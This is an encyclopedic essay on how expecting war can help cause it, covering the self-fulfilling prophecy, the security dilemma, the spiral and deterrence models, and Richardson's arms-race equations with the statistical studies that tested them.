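# Expectations of war as a cause of war

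## How expecting a war can help to cause it

Historians and political scientists have proposed that expecting a war can help to cause it. A government that believes a rival is going to attack may buy weapons, look for allies, call up its reservists or strike first. If the rival takes these steps as hostile and prepares for war too, the two can end up in a war that neither had planned. Scholars have used this idea to explain the outbreak of the First World War in 1914, and to explain why the Soviet war scare of 1983 might have been dangerous. They disagree about nearly every case, largely because once a war has started, it is hard to tell whether fear caused it or it would have happened anyway.

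The American sociologist Robert Merton named the general process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a new way, which then "makes the originally false conception come true". His example was an invented bank in 1932 that was sound until a rumour spread that it was about to fail. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, and because no bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, the rumour came true within two days.

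Merton gave war as another example. Two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Their representatives grow apart, each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, stockpiles grow, and "the anticipation of war helps create the actuality". Merton's word "helps" describes a contributing cause, and most of the later argument is about how much it contributes.

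### From expectation to attack

For two states, A and B, the process runs like this:

1. A's leaders come to believe that B will attack, although B has no such plan.
2. A prepares: it arms, signs alliances or moves troops.
3. B's leaders see the preparations and conclude, or at least fear, that A means to attack them.
4. B prepares in turn, and A's leaders take this as proof that they were right.
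5. One side decides that fighting now is safer than waiting, and attacks.

The middle steps can repeat for years, with each round of preparation strengthening the fear behind the next. B's leaders don't have to share A's opinion of them for this to happen. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd that would otherwise have gone home. The crowd fights back because the attack has changed what it has to gain or lose by fighting, even though it doesn't accept that it was a violent mob. Similarly, once A has armed, B has a reason to arm, whatever its leaders intended before.

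Much of this sequence appears in the run-up to the Peloponnesian War, which Athens and Sparta began in 431 BC. Corcyra (now Corfu) asked Athens for help against Corinth, an ally of Sparta. As Stadter (1983) recounts in *The Motives for Athens' Alliance with Corcyra*, its envoys argued that war with Sparta's side was coming soon and that Athens needed the alliance to prepare for it. The Athenians agreed to a purely defensive pact because, the historian Thucydides explains in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, they had begun to feel that the war was only a matter of time. Corinthian envoys then cited the pact at Sparta as evidence that Athens had long been preparing for war, and Thucydides has them scold the Spartans for letting an enemy double its strength "instead of crushing it in its infancy". Thucydides concluded that the growth of Athenian power and "the alarm which this inspired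 in Lacedaemon" (Sparta) made the war inevitable. It is harder to say whether the Athenians' expectation was false when they acted on it, since Corinth and Athens already had real quarrels.

Biggs argues that leaders act on a belief they have not checked because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses almost nothing, but one who leaves them in a failing bank loses everything, and waiting for better evidence makes that loss more likely. Similarly, a government that arms against an attack that never comes wastes money, while one that fails to arm may lose territory or its independence. The comparison makes governments look more reasonable than they are, however, because one depositor's withdrawal barely changes the fate of the bank, whereas either of two rival states can greatly change the odds of war. A government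 that considers only the danger of being caught unprepared ignores how its rival will respond. Biggs also allows that a politician may act in bad faith, provoking another state on purpose and still gaining from it, provided the public believes that the provoked state attacked without cause.

The American political scientist R. J. Rummel, in *Misperception, Cognitive Dissonance, Righteousness, And Conflict*, doubted the strong claim that people who expect war will wage it. He granted that expecting violence contributes to it. But he argued that expectations do not create opposing interests, and that interests and strength limit which wars people expect. Even someone with a gloomy view of humanity does not expect Nepal to invade India. This seems right, since for expectation to lead to war there must be a rival who could attack and usually a quarrel to attack over. But many states with capable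 rivals and standing quarrels never fight, so Rummel's point leaves open how often fear pushes such states into war.

### Why governments cannot simply check

A government that fears a neighbouring government has no equivalent of the police to call, because no authority above states can reliably stop or punish an attack. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common government, not chaos. Thomas Hobbes described the same predicament among individuals in *Leviathan* (1651), where he listed "diffidence", his word for distrust, as one of three principal causes of quarrel. He wrote that where no common power keeps people in awe, the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", or mastering others before they become dangerous.

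Anarchy would matter much less if governments could know each other's intentions. They can count a rival's tanks, but they can't rely on its denials, because a government planning an attack would also deny it. A promise made today does not bind the next leader. Intentions can also change as a state grows stronger. Robert Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, notes that a state may want nuclear weapons only for safety and grow more ambitious once it has them, or want them for expansion and then turn cautious because it has become a target. Even knowing exactly what its leaders want today would then not be enough to predict what they will want later.

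Leaders also misjudge how other countries see them. Jervis writes that leaders who build up their country's arms often assume nobody will feel threatened, because their own good intentions seem obvious to them. If the other side arms too, they think the mistake is the other side's. He gives the example of the United States and North Korea, which made nuclear agreements in 1994 and 2005. American officials believe that North Korea broke both. Jervis thinks there is much truth in this, but that the officials do not appreciate how far the United States failed to keep its own commitments, especially under the 1994 agreement.

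Jervis would begin the analysis of most foreign disputes by asking whether the hostility comes from a real conflict of interests or is at least partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. It can be both. Japanese leaders in the 1930s wanted to control Asia's raw materials because they expected a future war with the West and did not want to depend on imports during it. Britain and the United States were unwilling to let Japan control China and Southeast Asia. This conflict of interests was real, but an expectation of war had helped to produce it. Jervis finds it hard, even in retrospect, to think of what could have changed that expectation, given that Western powers had dominated China and refused to treat Japan as an equal.

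### Preemptive attack and preventive war

Leaders who expect war may start one for two reasons that people often confuse. They launch a preemptive attack when they believe the other side is about to attack and want the advantage of moving first. They start a preventive war when they believe they would have to fight a later war on worse terms. Jack Levy's *Preventive War* distinguishes the two by what the attacker wants. Leaders who preempt do not want war but feel they have no choice, while leaders who follow preventive logic want war in the short term to escape the risk of a worse one. Japan's decision to fight Russia in 1904 was partly preventive, since its leaders feared how much strength Russia could bring to East Asia once the Trans-Siberian railway was complete.

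Preemption rests on a forecast about the next hours or days, while preventive war rests on one about years ahead. If the preemptive forecast turns out to be wrong, the attacker has brought about the war it was trying not to lose, and the case closely fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The preventive forecast can't be checked, because once the attacker has struck, nobody can know whether the war it feared would have come later. Who fired first is also a poor guide to motive. Levy points out that leaders with a preventive motive sometimes prefer to provoke the rival into starting the war, so that the rival takes the blame.

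### Four kinds of forecast

A forecast of war can stand in several relations to the war itself, and only some of them are harmful.

| Kind of forecast | What happens after people act on it | What would have happened had nobody expected war |
|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | War | No war |
| Correct forecast of a war already coming | War | War, at about the same time |
| Self-defeating forecast | No war | War |
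| Forecast that changes only the timing | War | War, but earlier or later |

A forecast of war can defeat itself, for example if a warning leads the threatened state to defend itself so well that the enemy gives up. Merton mentioned this kind of forecast in a footnote and called it a "suicidal prophecy". Expecting a war can also change when it happens rather than whether it happens. This effect deserves more attention than it usually gets, because leaders who start preventive wars generally claim that war was coming anyway and that they only chose the date.

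A self-fulfilling prophecy of war and a correct forecast look the same in the historical record, because in both cases somebody predicted war and war came. Merton wrote that the person who predicted it will "cite the actual course of events as proof", and he called the result a "reign of error". People are seldom foolish to reason this way because, as Biggs observes, beliefs about danger usually do follow from danger. Anyone whose fear has come true will therefore naturally suppose that the threat caused the fear.

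People who expect a war may be predicting it correctly rather than causing it. Merton illustrated the self-fulfilling prophecy with an invented sound bank ruined by a run, and set the story in the Chicago panic of 1932. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks in the 1930s, including those in that panic. Runs could force sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but the banks that failed already differed from the survivors before the panic, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Most of the frightened depositors whose banks collapsed seem to have forecast correctly. Economists could discover this because they had many banks to compare, with financial records from before the panic, but there is no comparable sample of great-power wars.

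Suppose that 100 pairs of states go through a crisis in which both sides expect war, and that 50 of the crises end in war. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 would have ended in war if nobody had expected it, and that the expectation never prevented a war. Then the expectation made the difference in 30 of the 50 wars, or 60 per cent. In general, this share is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ is the chance of war with the expectation and p₀ is the chance without it. Historians can count the 50 wars, but they disagree about how many would have happened anyway, and the outbreak of a single war does not show whether it was one of them.

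### The test: would the war have come anyway?

To judge whether expecting a particular war helped cause it, we must therefore ask whether the war would have happened without that expectation. Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that scholars can hardly avoid such counterfactual questions when explaining a single event. One of his examples is the outbreak of the First World War, which we cannot compare with a 1914 in which everyone was calmer.

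The test also clears up a difficulty in Merton's definition, which requires the belief to be false at the start. It is not obvious what the truth about a rival's intentions was before the two sides began reacting to each other. Biggs meets the same problem with the police and the crowd. He asks whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had held back, and sets aside whether it was peaceable by nature. Likewise, A's initial belief that B would attack was false if B would not have attacked had A not acted on that belief.

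It is easy to ask carelessly whether a war would have happened if leaders had not expected it, and people tend to find the answer they wanted. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sets out rules to prevent this. One is to say exactly which war is meant and by when, such as a local war this summer or a general war within several years. Another is to change as little of the real past as possible. A third is to consider whether later events could have led to the same outcome anyway. Many people thought a 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku had led the United States to escalate the war in Vietnam, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that Pleikus were like streetcars, and that another would come along shortly. If calmer leaders would have got through one crisis, but the next would have led to the same war two years later, then the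 expectation of war changed only the date.

The rule about small changes is hardest to follow when the thing to remove is a belief. A historian can imagine an assassin's shot missing and leave the rest of the world as it was. But leaders who expected an attack usually had reasons, such as an earlier invasion or a rival's growing army, and removing those reasons changes much more than the expectation. The usable cases are those where the belief depended on something minor, such as a false report that one more telephone call would have corrected. Levy accepts as a small change an accidental break in a flow of information that normally runs smoothly, or the arrival of a different leader through a close election. The test is poorly suited to a general conviction that took forty years to form, and its answer will be less certain.

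Hindsight also biases judgments about whether expecting a war helped to cause it. People who know how an episode ended give that ending a higher prior probability than they would have given it beforehand, so a war that surprised almost everyone later seems to have been coming for decades. This favours both the view that the war was coming anyway and the forecasters who said so. Levy reports that people can partly overcome the bias by working through alternative scenarios.

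## The security dilemma

Two governments can come to expect war from each other even though neither wants it. The best-known explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 is an example. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that could do this could also stop German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, calls this half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could already stop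 German trade.

### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament a year later, in *History and Human Relations*. Jervis took up the idea in the 1970s and tried to work out when the dilemma is severe or mild. The three disagreed about where the dilemma comes from and how much it explains.

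Herz thought the security dilemma came from anarchy, under which groups gather power to be safe and so frighten their neighbours into doing the same. This can happen even if nobody is wicked, but Herz did not think all conflict arose this way. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler recall that Herz used Nazi Germany as an example of aggression that might come from ambition instead of fear.

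Butterfield traced the security dilemma to fear, and fear to human sinfulness, so he was less consistent about whether the two sides were innocent. He also thought the dilemma lay behind all wars. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) describes his view that statesmen could not overcome their mutual suspicion.

Jervis defined the dilemma as a situation in which "many of the means by which a state tries to increase its security" make other states less secure. He agreed with Herz about anarchy and the existence of real aggressors. Governments can do little about the dilemma if Butterfield was right, whereas if Jervis was, its severity depends on things they can partly change, such as the weapons they buy.

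### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. States live under anarchy.
2. No government can be certain of another's intentions, now or later.
3. Many of the forces that protect a state would also help it to attack.
4. The states concerned would be content to keep what they have.

When one of two states arms for safety, the other becomes less safe and has a reason to arm too. Both can then end up closer to war than either wished. This can happen without either side believing anything false, because a state that sees its neighbour arming is right to think that the neighbour could now do it more harm. Merton's depositors, by contrast, acted on a false rumour. The dilemma becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy only when one side goes from believing that the other could attack to believing that it will.

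Jervis argued that an arming state ends up less safe because its rival arms in response. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that this shows only that the state loses some of what its build-up gained, not that it ends up worse off than when it started. But the build-up can also make the state less safe by frightening the rival, which may then fight to make itself safer. The rival may also decide that the arming state is "greedy", Glaser's word for a state that wants to expand for reasons other than security.

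Glaser argues that uncertainty alone does not give a rival good reason to become more suspicious of a state that builds up its arms, because someone who has learned nothing new should not change their opinion. The build-up itself has to be evidence of greed. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is greedy. A greedy A would certainly build a new fleet, and an A concerned only with safety would build one half the time. If A builds the fleet, B should raise its estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33 per cent. B's reasoning is correct even if A is in fact concerned only with safety.

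### When the dilemma is severe

States have lived under anarchy in both peaceful and violent periods, so anarchy cannot explain the difference. Jervis proposed two variables that might explain it. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. The second is whether observers can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones.

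The offense-defense balance matters for arms races because it determines how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose 50 cents is enough. If state A buys $100 million of guns, state B can restore its safety with $50 million, A responds with $25 million, and the race dies out at a total of about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, each response is larger than the purchase that provoked it, and the race keeps growing. The balance also matters in a crisis, because a first-strike advantage gives even a peaceful government a reason to attack.

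The security dilemma also eases when states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A peaceful state can buy only defensive forces, its neighbours can see that it has done so, and an aggressor's purchases give them warning. Jervis thought a defensive advantage could only ease the dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces would come close to abolishing it. Governments have sometimes tried to create such a difference by treaty. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's fleet was then too small to defeat the American fleet far from Japan, and the Americans lacked the fortified bases that would have made attacking Japan easier.

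The two variables together give four possible worlds, which Jervis illustrated with the nuclear weapons of the 1970s:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Example: land-based missiles with several warheads each | The dilemma exists but is manageable. Example: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
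| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: missile submarines that the enemy can find and sink | Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that the enemy cannot find |

One missile with several warheads might destroy several enemy missiles on the ground, so the side that fires first gains an advantage. If each missile has one warhead and the targets are well protected, the attacker uses up more than one missile for each one it destroys, and attacking makes little sense. Both kinds of missile can be used for a first strike or for retaliation, so rivals can learn little about a state's intentions from its decision to buy them.

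Jervis argued that missiles on submarines were different because they were probably too inaccurate at the time to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would need forces for hunting submarines, and a peaceful state could choose not to build them. But he noted that a navy may also want such forces to protect merchant ships, or to learn how well its own submarines can hide.

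Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike, because forts usually come with armies that can also attack. Europe's leaders before 1914 believed that attackers had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so they behaved as if they lived in the doubly dangerous world. If they had understood the available technology, they would have been in the doubly stable one. Jervis admits that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers had avoided war in several earlier crises.

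In the 1950s, American and Soviet bombers and missiles were vulnerable to a first strike, and Jervis thinks the decade would have been more hazardous if leaders had realised this. Behaviour therefore depends on whether leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage, which makes the theory harder to test. Inferring those beliefs from the outbreak of a war would make the test circular.

### Is fear really the problem?

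The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists. If a state really wants what its neighbours have, they arm because they correctly understand its aims. This argument attacks the fourth premise. Glaser replies that a state can be both greedy and afraid. Restraint towards such a state may still be worthwhile, because making it feel safer can matter more than the military strength given up. One-sided concessions are certain to be a mistake only if the greedy state already feels secure.

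This seems right, but it does not show how many rivalries have involved a real aggressor, and a government that guesses wrong about its rival can suffer badly. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Jervis judges that their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a contented Germany, but that it "helped destroy Europe".

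John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, accepts the first two premises but draws a harsher conclusion. Offensive realists hold that anarchy pushes states to gain as much power as they can. Mearsheimer argues that no state can safely relax, because none can ever be sure that another will stay peaceful. But as Glaser notes, preparing for the worst is not always cautious, since it can lead a government to adopt policies that are too provocative.

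How certain a state must be of a threat before it acts also depends on how much it would suffer if it were wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by the time it could be sure of an attack.

Jervis later replied more directly in a 2002 article, which Booth and Wheeler discuss. He described the United States, the European Union, Japan, Australia, Canada and New Zealand as a community whose existence proved that peace was possible without a common government. Offensive realists strongly disputed this. Even if Jervis was right, Russia and China were outside the community, so the example does little to show that the United States could relax towards either of them.

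Keir Lieber and other critics deny that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, had already objected that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they must wait for enemy aircraft to come to them. If the critics are right, Jervis's way out of the security dilemma is in doubt, and the dilemma gets worse because every weapons purchase is a possible threat.

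Jervis conceded that no simple definition would separate offensive from defensive weapons and that nobody could readily classify warships or tactical aircraft. But he thought the extremes were clear enough. A line of forts cannot occupy a neighbour's territory. Tanks could have helped France in 1940, but France would not have needed them if Germany had none. Germany would have needed tanks even if France had none, because they were its only chance of breaking through the French lines. Glaser turns this kind of comparison into a general test of whether the attacker would do better if both sides had the weapon than if neither did.

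The test can show whether a weapon favours attack or defence, but not what its owner wants. Hitler also built forts, and according to Churchill, the German Foreign Minister explained in 1936 that once they were finished, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France could no longer enter German territory.

### The Cold War as a test

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) did not consider the Cold War an obvious security dilemma, even though each of the two heavily armed superpowers said it was only defending itself. He argued that scholars had to look in the archives to settle the question, because the same hostile act can come from fear or from ambition. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, the archives should show that both governments regretted the hostility and passed up chances to expand unless their safety required them. They should also show that fear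 of being exploited, more than the issue in dispute, was the main obstacle to any settlement.

Parts of the Cold War record fit the security dilemma. After the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could count on its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, leaders on both sides built weapons mainly because they feared inferiority. The Soviet army in Europe had an offensive posture, although the archives had revealed no serious plans for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe. Western leaders had to assume the worst, so the United States developed larger and more varied nuclear forces, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union. Jervis thinks a defensive posture would have served Soviet interests better, as Mikhail Gorbachev eventually realised.

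Much of the rest of the Cold War does not fit the security dilemma. Stalin put pressure on Iran and Turkey, and he authorised North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. His successors expected communism to spread everywhere, so they saw little sense in agreeing to preserve the status quo. American leaders would gladly have preserved it, but they did not believe it would last, and they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis concluded that the root of the conflict was "a clash of social systems" and that even the best diplomacy probably could not have ended it.

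Jervis still called the Cold War a "deep" security dilemma in places, meaning one in which both sides might give up expansion in return for safety but no arrangement could make them both safe. Booth and Wheeler question whether this is a security dilemma at all. Their doubt seems reasonable, since the original idea described a tragedy that better understanding might have prevented. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls asking Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not, and whether he believed such a thing existed; Jervis responded with questions of his own.

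The classification can also depend on how far back one traces a motive. Khrushchev may have put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which was an offensive aim. But he probably wanted that pressure to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, and those aims were largely defensive.

The missile crisis is also evidence against a simple link between expecting war and getting one. Leaders on both sides feared war, and Jervis finds that their fear made them more careful. President Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which in retrospect he probably did not have to do. Khrushchev accepted a secret promise when he could probably have held out for a public one.

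## The spiral model

The spiral model describes conflicts in which states that want only security provoke each other through fear and misreading. It adds misreading to the security dilemma, in which two governments can frighten each other without either making a mistake. Jervis set out the model in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He drew on Butterfield, who thought that people vividly feel their own fear of a rival but cannot imagine why the rival should fear them.

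Suppose again that state A arms only as a precaution, and that its leaders think this is obvious to state B. B's leaders can see only the new weapons, so they buy some of their own. Because A's leaders think B knows it is safe, they rule out fear as the reason and conclude that B wants to attack them or extort something from them. If B's leaders reason about A in the same way, every new weapon helps convince each side that the other is an aggressor.

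Jervis's examples include John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s. Dulles thought the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev already knew that the United States was not an aggressor and so did not need to be convinced of its good intentions. Someone who believes this will find it hard to see a new Soviet missile as a response to an American one.

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera criticises Jervis for never spelling out what a spiral consists of, and distinguishes three kinds. In the first, the security dilemma, a state knows that its arms threaten others but sees no other way to be safe. In the second, leaders threaten a rival on purpose because they wrongly expect it to give way. In the third, they injure a rival's interests without noticing. In 1950, for example, American leaders sent troops towards the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, without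 realising that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. A more honest account of a country's own past conduct might prevent this third kind of spiral, but it would do little for two states that understand each other and still cannot both be safe.

### Why the hostile belief survives

Once A's leaders believe that B is hostile, B can do little to change their minds. If B refuses a demand or enlarges its army, it is behaving as they expect an aggressor to. If B makes a concession, they can attribute it to weakness and decide that more pressure will produce more concessions, or they can suspect a trick. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied Dulles's public statements and found that he tended to attribute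 friendly Soviet behaviour to weakness.

Jervis did not think people who interpret evidence this way are simply being stupid. Nobody could hold a steady view of anything if they revised it with every new report, and a government that really was planning an attack might well make friendly gestures first. But leaders who are wrong about a rival will feel just as well supported by the evidence as leaders who are right.

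Officials also usually work in groups when they judge a rival, which may make first impressions harder to change. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment comparing groups with individuals. The groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when they received new information. An adversary can be resolute without being hostile, so this is only indirect evidence for the spiral model.

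A country can become more hostile without any of its leaders changing their minds. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that one state's military policy can shift the balance of power inside another. If state A builds a fleet, politicians in state B who always distrusted A may gain influence relative to those who wanted an agreement.

### The deterrence model

In the rival account, the deterrence model, war comes because an aggressor believes its opponent is weak or will not fight. The aggressor starts with a small demand. Its opponent gives way, hoping this will settle the matter, but the aggressor concludes that threats work and demands more. When the opponent decides to resist, the aggressor does not believe it, goes too far and starts a war it would have avoided if it had known its opponent would fight.

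*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, points out that both models explain war by misperception. In the spiral model, a state wrongly expects threats to make its rival behave better. In the deterrence model, it wrongly expects concessions to do so, and the rival then wrongly dismisses its later threats. Conciliation is therefore safer when the spiral model applies, and firmness is safer when the deterrence model applies. According to the note, both policies would work in some disputes and neither would in others, so misjudging a rival does not always make the outcome worse.

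The deterrence model is narrower than deterrence theory in general, with which people often confuse it. Glaser lists five assumptions that the model makes and the general theory does not:

- The adversary is very greedy.
- The two sides have few interests in common.
- The adversary knows that the defender only wants to keep what it has.
- The adversary will take concessions as a sign of weakness.
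- Backing down on one issue damages the defender's credibility on others.

The third assumption, that the rival knows the defender is harmless, is the opposite of what the spiral model assumes. Dulles believed this about Khrushchev. A government caught in a spiral will therefore think it is in the situation the deterrence model describes, so its confidence in that view is poor evidence that the view is correct.

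### Germany before 1914 and in the 1930s

Jervis associated the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second. Britain's quarrel with imperial Germany fits the spiral model fairly well. From 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz built a fleet meant to be too strong for Britain to risk fighting, which he expected would make Britain more accommodating. But Britain settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, and in 1909 it decided to build eight large battleships instead of the four its government had first planned. German leaders, remembering that the British had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 and seized the Danish fleet, then worried about a surprise attack. The Kaiser tried to calm British opinion by telling the *Daily Telegraph* that his navy was meant for use against Japan. Hardly anyone believed him, and the interview made relations worse.

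Two British officials drew opposing conclusions from largely the same record of German behaviour, and their disagreement closely matches the two models. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued in 1907 that Germany was behaving like a blackmailer, and that each concession would invite another demand. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the department's senior official, replied that to foreigners the British Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near.

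The naval race was not a pure spiral, however, since Germany did build its fleet against Britain. The race had also slowed by 1914, as Germany moved money from its navy to its army, and relations with Britain had improved. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones has argued that this improvement encouraged German leaders to hope that Britain would stay out of a European war. If so, the last years of peace fit the deterrence model better. But to refute the spiral model, as Glaser notes, a critic would have to show that Germany wanted war in 1914 for reasons other than insecurity.

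The 1930s are a much clearer case for the deterrence model. Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. Britain and France agreed at Munich that September to let him take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague six months later. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, but Hitler doubted they would. In August 1939 he told his commanders that the British and French leaders were "little worms" he had seen at Munich. The deterrence model is better at explaining why he dismissed the promise than at showing that an earlier threat would have kept the peace. Hitler wanted a war at some point, so a firmer policy in 1938 might have led to war sooner, though perhaps on better terms for his opponents.

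### How to tell which model applies

The MIT OpenCourseWare note suggests considering first whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. An aggressor that sees itself as one will take a concession as weakness. One that has convinced itself it is innocent may respond better to conciliation, and the note puts imperial Germany in this group. It also matters whether the rival's claims are legitimate, how strong the rival is, and whether what it wants would help it take more. Germany gained arms factories and several hundred good tanks in Czechoslovakia, for example, and used some of the tanks against France in 1940.

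These questions are easier to answer in retrospect. Hitler's early demands concerned German territory and German-speaking people. Other governments most needed to know what he would demand next, and making further concessions was a damaging way to find out.

Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, asks when two perfectly rational governments could learn each other's motives by watching what the other builds. Each state in his model is either greedy or interested only in security, and either trusting or fearful of the other. Neither knows which of these traits the other has. Each side first gathers imperfect intelligence, then chooses whether to build arms, and either can attack before or after seeing what the other has built. Kydd assumes that attacking first brings an advantage, because otherwise two states that wanted only security would have no reason to fight.

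Kydd's model confirms that a build-up can make a rival more suspicious even if everyone is rational and unbiased. In one pattern he describes, greedy states and sufficiently frightened security-seeking states build, but a trusting state with no wish to expand can avoid suspicion by not building. Kydd therefore relies less than Jervis on psychological mistakes, though leaders who wrongly assume that everyone knows they are harmless would make the problem worse.

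Restraint is evidence that a state is peaceful only if a greedy state would be less likely to show it. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is greedy, that a greedy A would hold back from building a fleet one time in ten, and that an A concerned only with safety would do so half the time. If A holds back, B should lower its estimate to (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 5 per cent. If a greedy A would also hold back half the time, B learns nothing and should stay at 20 per cent. A gesture that requires no sacrifice is therefore unconvincing, because a greedy state would make it too, but one that requires too much may leave a peaceful state in danger. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which arms races and war are especially damaging, are the most likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful.

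Real people may be harder to reassure than the players in such models. Yoder and Haynes tested reassurance in a laboratory and found less cooperation than their model predicted. People's behaviour depended heavily on how much they initially trusted the other player. Jervis suggested choosing policies that would not be disastrous under either model, such as buying mainly defensive weapons.

### Richardson's equations

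Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the arms of the two states, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those arms are growing. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm whatever the other did, and they are negative if the two states are friendly.

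The race settles down only if each round of arming provokes a smaller one. If y rises by one unit, the level at which x would settle rises by k/a. That raises the level at which y would settle by l/b times that amount. Each full round is therefore kl/ab times the size of the one before, so the rounds shrink only if ab is greater than kl.

The result is very sensitive to k. If the two states are identical, with a = 1 and g = 1, and have equal arms, then dx/dt = (k − 1)x + 1, which is zero when x = 1/(1 − k). Each side settles at 2 units of arms when k = 0.5 and at 10 when k = 0.9. When k = 1.1, their arms grow without limit. It would be hard to tell early on whether such a race was going to stop. If both states start with no arms, then after two units of time each has about 1.8 units of arms when k = 0.9 and 2.2 when k = 1.1. After twenty units of time, the figures are about 8.6 and 64.

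Goodwill can stop a race between two states that react strongly to each other, but only if they start with few enough weapons. With k = 1.1 and g = −1, two states that start with fewer than 10 units each will disarm completely, while two that start with more than 10 each will race.

Richardson tested his theory on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase was almost exactly proportional to the amount by which the total exceeded about £194 million. The fit is striking but rests on only four yearly increases. It also cannot distinguish the spiral model from the deterrence model, because k would be high whether a state was reacting out of fear or trying to stay strong enough to attack. Richardson said his equations described only "what people would do if they did not stop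 to think". The equations also do not include war, so a reader has to assume that an arms race without limit would end in war.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have tested the link between arms races and war by comparing how often disputes in which a state threatened or used force became wars, with and without an arms race beforehand. In 1979, Michael Wallace reported that disputes preceded by an arms race became wars far more often. In 1983, Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure of arms races, and he found that much of Wallace's result came from splitting the world wars into many separate disputes. Diehl's own analysis found a difference small enough that chance could easily explain it.

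*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) then combined different measures of arms races with different sets of disputes. Arms races had a positive and statistically significant link to war in every combination, and removing the disputed cases from the world wars made little difference. Miller (2025) compared confrontations between rival states, counting those that killed at least 1,000 people as wars, and got a similar result.

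| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
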